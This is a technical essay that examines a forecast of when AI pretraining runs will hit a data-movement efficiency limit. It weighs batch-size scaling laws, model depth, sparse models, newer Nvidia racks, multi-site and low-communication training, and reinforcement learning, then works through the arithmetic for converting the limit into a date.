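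The three laws nearly agree at 3e20 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in the two studies. They give different limits because they are extrapolated over nearly eight more orders of magnitude.

Small differences in the exponent matter so much because they compound. Larger batches raise the limit, a run at the higher limit can use larger batches still, and those raise the limit again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work this out in an appendix, starting from a GPT-3-sized run of 3e23 FLOP with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens. Their result amounts to

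limit = 3e23 × (2e28 / 3e23)^(1 / (1 − 2*a*))

where *a* is the exponent for batch size minus the exponent for layers. If the two grow equally fast, *a* is zero and the limit is 2e28 FLOP. With *a* at 0.1 it is about 3e29, and with *a* at 0.2 about 3e31. At 0.5 there is no limit at all, because the work that chips can share grows as fast as the run.

The 2024 laws correspond to an *a* of roughly 0.1 and 0.2, but their limits in the table are ten and a hundred times higher than the equation gives for those values. The starting batch size probably explains most of the gap. For a run the size of GPT-3, the two published formulas give batches of about 8 million and 14 million tokens, instead of the 4 million assumed in the equation. With those batch sizes, the equation gives limits of about 2e30 and 1e33 FLOP, much closer to the simulation.

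### What the two studies measured

Zhang and colleagues trained Transformers of five sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on a public collection of web text. They trained each with batches of about 131,000 tokens on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and noted the final loss. Then they counted the steps each model needed to reach the same loss with other batch sizes, up to 8.4 million tokens, adjusting the other training settings for each batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that reached this loss with no more than 20% extra data. It rose from about 380,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

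The larger models had also been trained on more text, so the researchers then varied model size and data separately. When they fixed the data at 3.1 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones. When they fixed the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from about a quarter to four times the Chinchilla amount, the critical batch size grew about as much as when both increased. This is why their law depends on the amount of data but not on model size.

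The study measured the right quantity with some care, but its largest runs used about 25 billion tokens. A run of 2e28 FLOP would use about 260 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as many. Theory doesn't establish whether the exponent holds at that scale. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear regression, a much simpler problem, the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of data, but the exponent depends on the properties of the data.

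The exponent also depends on how critical batch size is defined. Under McCandlish and colleagues' definition, Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves imply that critical batch size grew fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while compute grew 200-fold. Critical batch size therefore grew roughly as compute to the power 0.31, close to the DeepSeek law. Growth is slower under the 20% definition because its formula includes a constant, based on the small reference batch, that matters most for the smallest models. But growth slowed among the larger models under either definition, so 0.31 may be too high for extrapolation.

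DeepSeek's law has weaker support as a guide to the limit. According to a later edition of *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), DeepSeek's study covered eight compute budgets from 1e17 to 3e20 FLOP, with ten combinations of model and data size at each. Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek looked for the batch size that gives the lowest loss. The limit depends instead on the largest batch that wastes little data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph add that many of the models were trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

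The DeepSeek law would have to hold for another 13 orders of magnitude to put the limit at 3e33 FLOP. A single batch would then contain about 26 billion tokens, more than Zhang and colleagues' largest model was trained on in total.

### What later evidence favours

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size on somewhat larger models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and did so directly instead of inferring it from gradient noise. The critical batch size grew during training and followed a similar pattern at both model sizes, which fits the finding that model size matters little. The researchers then trained OLMo 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, with batches that started small and grew. This run reached a slightly better loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

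A run that uses 43% fewer steps on the same data has batches about 1.75 times larger on average. If a run near the efficiency limit could make its batches that much larger throughout, the limit would triple. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the small batches at the start leave less work to divide among the chips.

Other researchers have begun to rely on Zhang and colleagues' law. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of at least 20%. This use shows some confidence in the law but doesn't test it.

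Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8e25 FLOP in batches of 16 million tokens, gives a rough check at much larger scale. For that run, the baseline gives a batch size of about 9 million tokens, Zhang and colleagues' law over 25 million, and DeepSeek's law nearly 70 million. GPT-3 used batches of 4 million tokens and less than a hundredth of the compute, so batch size grew with compute to the power 0.29 between the two models.

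Two models from different companies don't establish a law, and Falcon-180B still used a batch size of 4 million tokens in 2023. A developer's chosen batch size may also differ from the critical one. Meta may have exceeded the critical size, accepting some waste to keep its GPUs busy, or it may have stayed below it. In line with the theory, Meta increased the batch size during pretraining, as *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) notes.

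This evidence favours faster growth than the baseline assumes. Zhang and colleagues' law is the better guide because it rests on direct measurements of language models, while the baseline combines a conjecture about noise with a scaling law for loss. Their law implies an efficiency limit of about 3e30 FLOP, though an extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI reported in the forecast's companion article that using this law would raise the limit by two orders of magnitude, but kept 2e28 FLOP as the headline figure.

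Better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, might allow even larger batches. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimizer that relies only on gradients. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the loss, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think these methods could greatly increase the critical batch size. But they doubt the methods will be practical for the largest runs, because calculating the full curvature is usually intractable and approximations can be unstable.

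A developer can also exceed the critical batch size, but the run then needs more data. Suppose a run at the efficiency limit uses batches that need 20% more data than the minimum. If McCandlish and colleagues' formula holds, batches five times larger would need 100% more. Even with the additional data, the cluster could train a model with three times as many parameters in the same time. This would effectively raise the limit ninefold, but the run would need about two-thirds more arithmetic than an equally good run with the smaller batches. Achieving the same increase by adding GPUs at falling utilization would cost about as much.

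### Fewer layers

Halving the number of layers helps as much as doubling the batch size, if the model performs equally well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the best balance between depth and width, so they looked at the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained for the Chinchilla study. In those models, the number of layers grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.27. A model with ten times as many parameters had about 1.9 times as many layers, while in the baseline its batches can be about 2.2 times larger. The two effects nearly cancel, so a fixed ratio of batch size to layers works as an approximation.

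The rule fits the Chinchilla models closely, but it only describes the shapes that Hoffmann and colleagues chose. They didn't test how much better or worse other shapes would perform. Epoch AI therefore calls the rule weak evidence of how developers will choose depth in future.

Zhang and colleagues made a 12-layer model with 151 million parameters four times larger, either by doubling its width or by increasing its depth to 48 layers. Both versions benefited equally from larger batches, so a developer who chose a wider model over a deeper one wouldn't have to use smaller batches. But the comparison doesn't show whether a very wide, shallow model predicts text as well as a deeper one with the same number of parameters.

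If models stayed at 100 layers as they grew, the efficiency limit under the equation above would be about 5e30 FLOP, even with the baseline's slow growth in batch size. But a model at that limit would have some 200 trillion parameters, and each layer would represent every token with about 500,000 numbers, around 40 times as many as in Falcon-180B. Epoch AI considers constant depth less plausible than faster growth in batch size.

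### Sparse models

A sparse model's limit depends on whether larger batches can offset the formula's division by the number of experts. The simulator assumes they offset it exactly, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph know of no evidence for this.

With 64 experts, a number used in earlier research on sparse models, the limit of 2e28 FLOP would fall to about 3e26 if batches couldn't grow at all and rise to about 1e30 if they could grow in proportion to the number of experts. Some growth seems likely, because each expert processes only a share of the tokens and so gets a noisier gradient than a dense layer would from the same batch.

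The lower figure also depends on how much text a sparse model needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens for every parameter, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use. If the best amount of data instead scaled with only the active parameters, the number of experts would drop out of the formula, and the limit for a sparse model would equal that for a dense one, without any increase in batch size. They list this as a question for further research.

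### Training on fewer tokens

Training a larger model on less text would raise both the efficiency limit and the latency limit, because bigger matrices leave more work to divide among chips. With batch size and depth unchanged, the efficiency limit is inversely proportional to tokens per parameter, so training on 5 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would quadruple it.

Training on fewer tokens per parameter would raise the limit but produce a worse model for the same compute. Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter would raise the limit nearly 20-fold, but Chinchilla scored higher with about the same compute and more tokens per parameter.

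Using less data per parameter may also raise the limit less than it first appears. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, less data means a smaller critical batch size, and under the Chinchilla models' rule, a larger model has more layers. With both effects included, cutting the data from 20 tokens per parameter to 5 raises the limit only about 1.6-fold.

For the same reason, the limit may fall less than the basic formula implies when developers train on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as many now do. Nesov's estimates for a leading 2026 model work out to about 130 tokens per active parameter. For a dense model with that ratio, the limit would fall 6.5-fold if batch size and depth stayed the same, but less than twofold if both followed these laws.

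## Whether better connections or several sites move the limit

A faster network could also raise the limit, without the changes in training method that larger batches and shallower models require. The headline limit of 2e28 FLOP assumes nodes of eight H100s joined by InfiniBand. By 2024, Nvidia also offered the H100 SuperPOD, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe as extending the faster NVLink network from one node to a pod of 32 nodes. This let each node receive data from other nodes 4.5 times as fast.

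The limit rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth, so a faster network raises it enormously. Each node can also work efficiently on a block of parameters small enough to stay in the chips' fast on-chip memory, so main memory is no longer a bottleneck. Based on bandwidth alone, the formula gives a limit of 1e34 FLOP. But latency makes training inefficient beyond about 3e30 FLOP, so the paper puts the limit for such a network near 1e30 FLOP.

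That is a serious objection to a headline figure of 10^28, but in 2024 it was mostly theoretical. The Next Platform, a website that covers data-centre hardware, reports that no one, not even Nvidia, put the full SuperPOD into production, so InfiniBand was the fair assumption at the time. The objection has become stronger since, because Nvidia's next generation of systems, Blackwell, built on the SuperPOD.

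### Why bandwidth and latency have to improve together

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran their simulator with hypothetical hardware. The table shows the efficiency limit in each case.

| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 nodes joined by InfiniBand | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| The same, with all latency cut tenfold | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
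| NVLink speeds and latency cut tenfold | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and latency cut tenfold | 9e31 FLOP | 6e32 FLOP |

For dense models, lower latency raises the limit 5-fold and faster links raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. The combined gain is so large because faster links let developers divide the work into smaller pieces, and lower latency makes it worthwhile to do so. In the worked example for H100s, the smallest multiplication that keeps a node busy takes about 104 microseconds, so reducing the unavoidable delay from 9 microseconds to 0.9 saves little. With the SuperPOD's bandwidth, a multiplication lasting only 0.14 microseconds would be large enough to keep the node busy, but the node still couldn't finish one in less than 9 microseconds.

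The paper concludes that better connections might add at most two orders of magnitude, but its table shows more than three. The smaller figure seems to start from the 10^30 FLOP that fast links already allow. From there, a tenfold cut in latency raises the latency limit 100-fold. According to the paper, latency is unlikely to fall below 0.9 microseconds with anything like present technology, because that is only a few times longer than one access to a GPU's main memory.

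### From 8 GPUs to 72

Nvidia's current systems put 72 GPUs on one NVLink network instead of 8. The first was the Blackwell GB200 NVL72, a single rack whose GPUs can exchange a total of 130 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. Nvidia now lists the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as available.

| Per GPU | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs on one NVLink network | 8 | 72 | 72 |
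| 16-bit arithmetic, FLOP a second | 1e15 | 2.5e15 | 4e15 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, FLOP a second | 2e15 | 5e15 | 1.75e16 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB a second | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink bandwidth, TB a second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Outside network, TB a second | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The network figures add both directions together. The figure for Rubin's outside bandwidth comes from Nvidia's developer site, which lists 1.6 terabits a second per GPU in each direction. Some of Rubin's other specifications are lower now than at its launch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 22 terabytes a second for the memory, and Nvidia's original NVLink figure works out to 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU.

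Blackwell continued the pattern that gave the H100 a lower limit than the A100. Its arithmetic is 2.5 times as fast as the H100's, but its connection to the outside network is no faster. Rubin partly reverses this, because its network connection and its 16-bit arithmetic are both four times as fast as the H100's. But its 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast, and Nvidia also advertises training with 4-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit speed.

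Other companies build similar systems. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) list Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios racks as competitors and note that Google linked its TPU chips at rack scale before Blackwell.

### The estimate for current racks

Published specifications are enough to recalculate the bandwidth limit for these racks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treated a node of eight GPUs as one big chip, and a rack of 72 can count as one chip too if its internal network is fast enough. The calculation below uses their formula rather than a simulation, and keeps their assumptions of 4-million-token batches, 100 layers and three months of training.

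A Blackwell rack can do 9e16 multiply-accumulates a second with 16-bit numbers and receive 1.8e12 numbers a second from outside. The smallest efficient block of parameters then has about 67,000 rows and columns, and memory speed requires processing at least 625 tokens at a time. With these values, the formula gives about 2e29 FLOP, ten times the limit for H100s.

Most of the gain comes from putting more GPUs on the same fast network. If nothing else changed, grouping nine times as many GPUs would let nine times as many work efficiently on the same model. The limit grows with the square of that number, so it would rise 81-fold. Blackwell's faster arithmetic, without more outside bandwidth, lowers the limit by a factor of about 40, and its faster memory raises it by a factor of nearly 6.

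Rubin's bandwidth limit is about 5e31 FLOP on the same basis. This is above the efficient latency limit of 3e30 FLOP, so latency would be the constraint. Latency also limits the SuperPOD, even with ordinary InfiniBand between pods.

Lower precision complicates the comparison, because the limit falls if chips calculate with 8-bit numbers but still exchange and store 16-bit ones.

| System | 16-bit numbers throughout | 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit data |
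|---|---|---|
| H100, 8 GPUs | 2e28 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
| Blackwell, 72 GPUs | 2e29 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP |
| Rubin, 72 GPUs | 3e30 FLOP (latency) | about 1e29 FLOP |

A run with 8-bit arithmetic finishes at least as fast as the 16-bit version despite the lower limit in the right-hand column, just as the H100 is faster than the A100 despite having a lower limit. The 16-bit column is therefore the better guide to how large a run can get before a developer is worse off than the headline forecast assumed.

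These estimates are as uncertain as the original, and latency could lower them. At Blackwell's limit, each multiplication takes about 31 microseconds. That is roughly the delay measured for small messages between eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs with standard software, so latency might begin to matter near that limit. Developers would have to improve the software before Rubin could get near 3e30.

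Nvidia projects that training a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is only 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's, so the projection implies slightly better utilization on Rubin. This is a vendor's projection, but it fits the specifications, in which bandwidth to memory and to other racks grows along with arithmetic speed.

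The forecast holds only if the efficiency limit stays fixed while training runs grow towards it. On these figures, the limit has already risen by one or two orders of magnitude for developers with the newest racks. Further gains from larger groups of GPUs would be smaller. Blackwell's NVLink network can connect up to 576 GPUs, according to The Next Platform, but by the same arithmetic latency would already limit a group that large.

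### Training one model at several sites

Developers have begun to spread training over several buildings or cities, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes both cases, along with Microsoft's plans to link distant data centres for training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also says companies are quietly adopting the approach.

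Distance between the sites is a limited obstacle, because they can use data parallelism and exchange gradients only once per step. The more frequent tensor-parallel traffic stays within each site.

Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical training run of 5e28 FLOP on 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. The model is sparse, with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. It would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens that each take about 4.8 seconds to process.

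Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring. Sending the gradients takes another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even if the GPUs did nothing during the exchange, training would take only about 5% longer. Epoch AI estimated the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

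The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of training data. Zhang and colleagues' law would give a batch of about 270 million tokens instead, and the exchange would then lengthen each step by up to 19%. The worked example for H100s uses batches of only 4 million tokens. Each step lasts about 120 milliseconds, and exchanging gradients over the same fibre would take about half that time. Developers could reduce the loss by overlapping the exchange with arithmetic or by installing more fibre, but they can't get below the 24 milliseconds.

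Using several sites doesn't raise the efficiency limit either. The traffic that sets the limit flows between the chips that share one copy of the model. In the H100 example, the cluster holds 34 copies, each on about 9,000 nodes. If a developer put each copy in a different city, every node would still have the same amount of work and the same network inside its site. Epoch AI's analysis assumes that developers have already solved how to coordinate the GPUs within each site, so it isn't evidence that a run of 5e28 FLOP would be efficient.

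Using several sites can make it easier to assemble a cluster large enough to reach the limit. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can, because linking sites takes more engineering work and creates more places where a run can fail. It expects them to use several sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites can save far more bandwidth by not combining their gradients at every step. Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 by default. The sites then average their parameter changes and use the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update a shared model, from which they all continue. The sites communicate every few minutes instead of every few hundred milliseconds.

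Separate replicas diverge between rounds, so this isn't equivalent to ordinary training. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on loss in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one to eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps, searching for the best settings in each case. They then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the difference in final loss compared with ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens, so negative numbers are better.

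| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With two replicas, the method slightly helps the larger models. With more replicas there is a penalty, but it shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, which Charles and colleagues take as a sign that the method improves with scale. With four replicas, however, the penalty at 10 billion parameters was no smaller than at 2.4 billion, so it may not disappear.

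Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Extending the trend to 10,000 replicas, it finds that a run would need about six times as much compute as centralized training. A company with a handful of large sites would need much less extra compute.

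In simulations by Charles and colleagues, training a model the size of Llama 3 405B with ordinary data parallelism required about 127 gigabits a second of bandwidth between sites for half the training time to go to arithmetic. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced this to 2 gigabits a second.

Infrequent synchronization helps with slow links between sites, but it hardly changes the efficiency limit, because it would nearly eliminate data-parallel traffic while leaving tensor-parallel traffic unchanged. In the H100 example, each node receives about nine times as much data from tensor parallelism as from data parallelism.

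DiLoCo could still raise the limit indirectly, by allowing larger batches. The trends that Charles and colleagues fitted imply that, for a model with 10 billion parameters, the best batch size with two replicas is about three times the best for ordinary training. If that also held for the largest useful batch in a run near the limit, the limit would rise ninefold. DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, but it also worked with larger batches than ordinary training. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the momentum in the occasional shared update, so a developer with one large cluster could get it too.

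All of this evidence comes from small runs. The 10-billion-parameter model used about 1.2e22 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute of a run at the headline limit. The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. One of them, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, synchronizing every 100 steps. Its sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for 7 minutes. The model was about as capable as others trained with similar compute, so the loss in quality seems to have been modest. No developer has publicly said that it trained a frontier model this way, and Google used ordinary data parallelism when it split Gemini 2.5's training across sites.

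### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining, because separate copies of the model can attempt separate problems. The GPUs running one copy can generate text for minutes without receiving anything from the rest of the cluster, then send back only text and scores.

According to Epoch AI, generating a token takes fewer operations than the backward pass that learns from it, but more GPU time, because the arithmetic units wait while the GPU repeatedly reads the model from memory. Developers also discard many of the model's attempts. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from more than 800 nodes over the internet. It discarded any group of attempts that were all equally good, since the model can't learn anything from them. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did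 the training.

The writers don't have to wait for every update either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they use a version of the model that is often two to five updates old while the new one is being sent. This hides most of the communication delay.

If four-fifths of the compute for reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts, only the remaining fifth is subject to the efficiency limit. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 2e28 FLOP over three months, then uses another 2e28 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total would be 4e28 FLOP, twice the headline limit, though neither stage would exceed that limit.

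But this works only if reinforcement learning gets extra time. If both stages have to fit into the same three months on the same cluster, pretraining reaches its limit at a smaller amount of compute, because the cluster trains a smaller model and has less work to divide among the same number of chips. Halving the time for pretraining cuts its limit to a quarter, or 5e27 FLOP. With compute divided equally between the stages, the largest efficient run would be 1e28 FLOP in total, half the headline figure.

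Reinforcement learning also has a sequence of steps that more chips can't shorten, because a model writes one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes over eight minutes. If each round of attempts has to wait for the previous one to finish, only about 16,000 rounds fit into three months. Developers can overlap rounds by generating attempts with a slightly outdated model, and they can make each round larger. But whether very large rounds keep helping is the same kind of question as how far batch sizes can grow in pretraining.

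## Turning a compute limit into a date

If the largest training run grows by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a limit is

years = ln(limit / largest run) / ln(growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 4.2× a year, each factor of ten takes 1.6 years and each doubling takes just under six months. The forecast therefore needs only three numbers, but its sources give more than one value for each of them.

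### Where "three years" comes from

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 1e28 FLOP in their abstract, "two orders of magnitude" above the largest run to date. That 100-fold gap implies a largest run of about 1e26 FLOP. But the largest run in the data they cite was 5e25 FLOP, so the gap is 200-fold, or 400-fold using their best guess of 2e28 FLOP for the limit.

| Gap | Inputs | Years at 4.2× | Date, counted from November 2024 |
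|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | The abstract's round numbers | 3.2 | January 2028 |
| 200-fold | 5e25 to 1e28 FLOP | 3.7 | July 2028 |
| 400-fold | 5e25 to 2e28 FLOP | 4.2 | January 2029 |

"About three years" fits the round numbers, but it fits the figures in the companion article less well. There, Epoch AI gives 5e25 FLOP for the largest run, 2e28 FLOP for the limit and 4–5× for yearly growth, and estimates that reaching the limit will take "around 3 years". Those figures give 3.7 years at 5× and 4.3 years at 4×.

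The starting date can account for the difference. Google announced Gemini Ultra, the 5e25 run, in December 2023, eleven months before the paper appeared. If compute grows 4.2× a year from that date, it closes the 400-fold gap in early 2028, a little over three years after November 2024. At the companion article's 4–5× a year, the gap closes 2.8 to 3.4 years after November 2024. The article doesn't specify which starting date it used.

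The choice of starting date depends on how to interpret the eleven months to November 2024, when no known training run beat the 5e25 FLOP record set in December 2023. Starting from November 2024 assumes that growth resumes from 5e25 and never makes up for the delay, while starting from December 2023 assumes that the next record will catch up with the trend line from that date. That line implied a run of nearly 2e26 FLOP by November 2024, and none was known. But Grok 3 followed in February 2025 at an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, well above the line, so December 2023 turned out to be the better starting date.

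The paper's other date doesn't follow from its inputs. It puts the latency limit, at about 10^31 FLOP, "about seven years away". At 4.2× a year, growing from the implied 1e26 FLOP to that limit takes 8.0 years, or 9.0 with the more exact figures of 5e25 and 2e31. Getting from 1e26 to 10^31 in seven years would require growth of about 5.2× a year. Alternatively, the seven years may refer to the lower latency limit of 3e30 FLOP, at which delays begin to reduce utilization. That roughly fits, since runs starting from 1e26 would reach it in 7.2 years. The paper doesn't show the calculation, so both explanations are guesses.

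These are all release dates, because the growth rate is calculated from models' release dates. A developer would reach the limit earlier. A model released in February 2028 after three months of pretraining and a few more of post-training would have started training around the middle of 2027. Its cluster would have to be ready by then.

### How errors in the inputs carry through

The table starts from the 100-fold case and changes one input at a time.

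| Change | Years to the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | |
| Growth of 4.9× a year | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Growth of 3.6× a year | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Growth of 3.3× a year | 3.9 | +0.6 |
| Largest run 3 times larger | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Largest run 3 times smaller | 4.0 | +0.8 |
| Limit 10 times lower | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Limit 10 times higher | 4.8 | +1.6 |
| Limit 100 times higher | 6.4 | +3.2 |
| Batch sizes follow Zhang and colleagues' law | 6.7 | +3.5 |
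| Batch sizes follow the DeepSeek law | 11.5 | +8.3 |

Growth rates of 3.6× and 4.9×, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval, give dates only about eight months apart. Including the AlphaGo systems lowers the rate to 3.3×, which delays the date by less than a year. Uncertainty about the limit has a much larger effect. The estimate gives the limit a margin of one or two orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude moves the date by 1.6 years.

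The two batch-size laws multiply the limit by about 150 and 150,000. Counting from November 2024, the first moves the date to the middle of 2031. The second, the DeepSeek law, moves it to the spring of 2036, which is no longer the near future.

An error in the growth rate compounds, so its effect on the date is proportional to the length of the forecast. For the gap of five orders of magnitude to the latency limit, the same interval of 3.6–4.9× a year gives anything from 7.2 to 9.0 years. Errors in the other two inputs shift the date by the same amount however long the forecast is. If the limit is twice as high as assumed, the date is just under six months later, whether the gap is 100-fold or a million-fold.

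The limit accounts for most of the uncertainty in the date, partly because its formula raises the physical inputs to high powers. Doubling the batch size or the training time adds about a year to the date, and doubling the network bandwidth adds 1.9 years. A factor of two in any of these inputs therefore shifts the date more than the whole published interval for the growth rate does.

Some of these errors would have shown up already. If the limit were ten times lower, at 2e27 FLOP, the 4.2×-per-year line from Gemini Ultra would have crossed it in the middle of 2026, and if it were 2e26, in late 2024. The lower half of the estimated range therefore gives dates that have already passed, so most of the remaining uncertainty is toward later dates. But outsiders can't rule out a low limit without knowing the utilization of the largest runs.

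### When the limit rises too

The formula holds the limit still while the runs grow. If the limit also rises by a steady factor, the runs gain on it more slowly:

years = ln(limit / largest run) / ln(growth rate of runs / growth rate of limit)

If new hardware doubled the limit every year, training runs growing 4.2× a year would narrow the gap by a factor of only 2.1 a year. A 100-fold gap would then take 6.2 years to close, instead of 3.2 with a fixed limit. If the limit rose as fast as training compute, runs would never reach it.

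Nvidia's recent systems raise the estimated limit from 2e28 FLOP for H100s to about 2e29 for a Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs, which postpones the date by 1.6 years. Rubin racks raise it to about 3e30, which postpones the date by 3.5 years compared with H100s. Zhang and colleagues' law gives the same delay, but for a different reason. With the paper's batch sizes and latencies, faster connections cannot postpone the date much beyond 3.5 years, because latency becomes the constraint.

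### Restarting from Grok 4

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP. The limit of 2e28 FLOP is 40 times larger. If the largest runs grow 4.2× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they reach the limit after 2.6 years, in early 2028, the same date as before.

Grok 4 lies almost exactly on the 4.2× line from Gemini Ultra, so extrapolating from it at the same rate has to give the same date, and the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The remaining gap is smaller, though, so an error in the growth rate has less time to build up. Across the published interval, the date ranges only from November 2027 to May 2028.

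Grok 4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about the resources for Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled them up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. To perform 5e26 FLOP in that time with 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have needed a utilization of about 57%. At the roughly 40% that Meta achieved with Llama 3, the same hours would give about 3.5e26 FLOP, and the date would be three months later. The date shifts more across outsiders' estimates, which range from 1e26 FLOP (March 2029) to 1e27 FLOP (August 2027).

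A slowdown after Grok 4 would matter even more. If growth fell to 2× a year, closing the 40-fold gap would take 5.3 years, until late 2030. If no run had beaten Grok 4 by September 2026, average growth since Gemini Ultra would be 2.3× a year, close to that 2× rate.

There are also reasons to consider other growth rates between 2× and 4.2× a year. On Epoch AI's older figures, growth would slow to 2.7× a year if training runs stopped getting longer, and the largest run would reach 2e28 FLOP in March 2029. If the largest run grew only as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5× a year, the date would be July 2029.

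Company budgets suggest faster growth. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, so OpenAI's 3× yearly growth in compute spending would buy about 4.5× as much computing each year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending is growing even faster and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. The largest training run could keep up with the trend if it used a constant share of a company's total computing, but serving users may be taking a growing share.

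Slower growth moves the date more than faster growth does. Starting from Grok 4, raising annual growth from 4.2× to 8× would bring the date forward by less than ten months, while lowering it to 2× would push the date back by almost three years. As growth approaches 1×, the time to the limit approaches infinity. So even if faster and slower growth are equally likely, a delay is more likely than an equally large advance.

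### What the published interval covers

An extrapolated date can be wrong because the fitted growth rate is slightly off, individual runs stray from the trend, or the trend itself changes. The 3.6–4.9× interval reflects only the uncertainty in the fitted rate.

The interval comes from resampling, so it reflects only how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are on the list. Adding more models narrows it, just as asking more people reduces the error in a poll.

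The scatter of individual runs doesn't shrink in this way. The forecast is for a single run, the first to exceed the limit, which may come early or late even if the growth rate is known exactly. In Epoch AI's cross-validation, the average squared error for frontier models was 0.51, with compute measured in orders of magnitude. A typical model was therefore about a factor of five above or below the line, equivalent to more than a year of growth.

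That overstates the scatter for record-setting runs, because Epoch AI's sample also includes models that were only the tenth largest when they came out. Grok 3, for example, used 1.7 times the compute on the 4.2× line from Gemini Ultra, which put it four to five months ahead of schedule. But the record rises in jumps, and the one from Gemini Ultra to Grok 3 was about ninefold and took 14 months. If the record stood at 5e27 FLOP, another ninefold jump would take it from well below the limit to more than twice the limit, and the date would depend on when one company finished one run.

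Scatter also affects the starting point. A forecast that starts from the current record may start from a model that was unusually large for its time. If Gemini Ultra used twice the training compute that the long-run trend gives for December 2023, every later point on a line drawn from it is also twice as high as it should be, and the forecast date for reaching the limit is about six months too early.

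A change in the trend is the most serious of these errors, because its effect grows with time and the old data may show no sign of it. Resampling models released before May 2024 can't produce a slowdown that begins in 2026. The interval estimates how fast compute had been growing, and using it for the future assumes that growth will continue in the same way.

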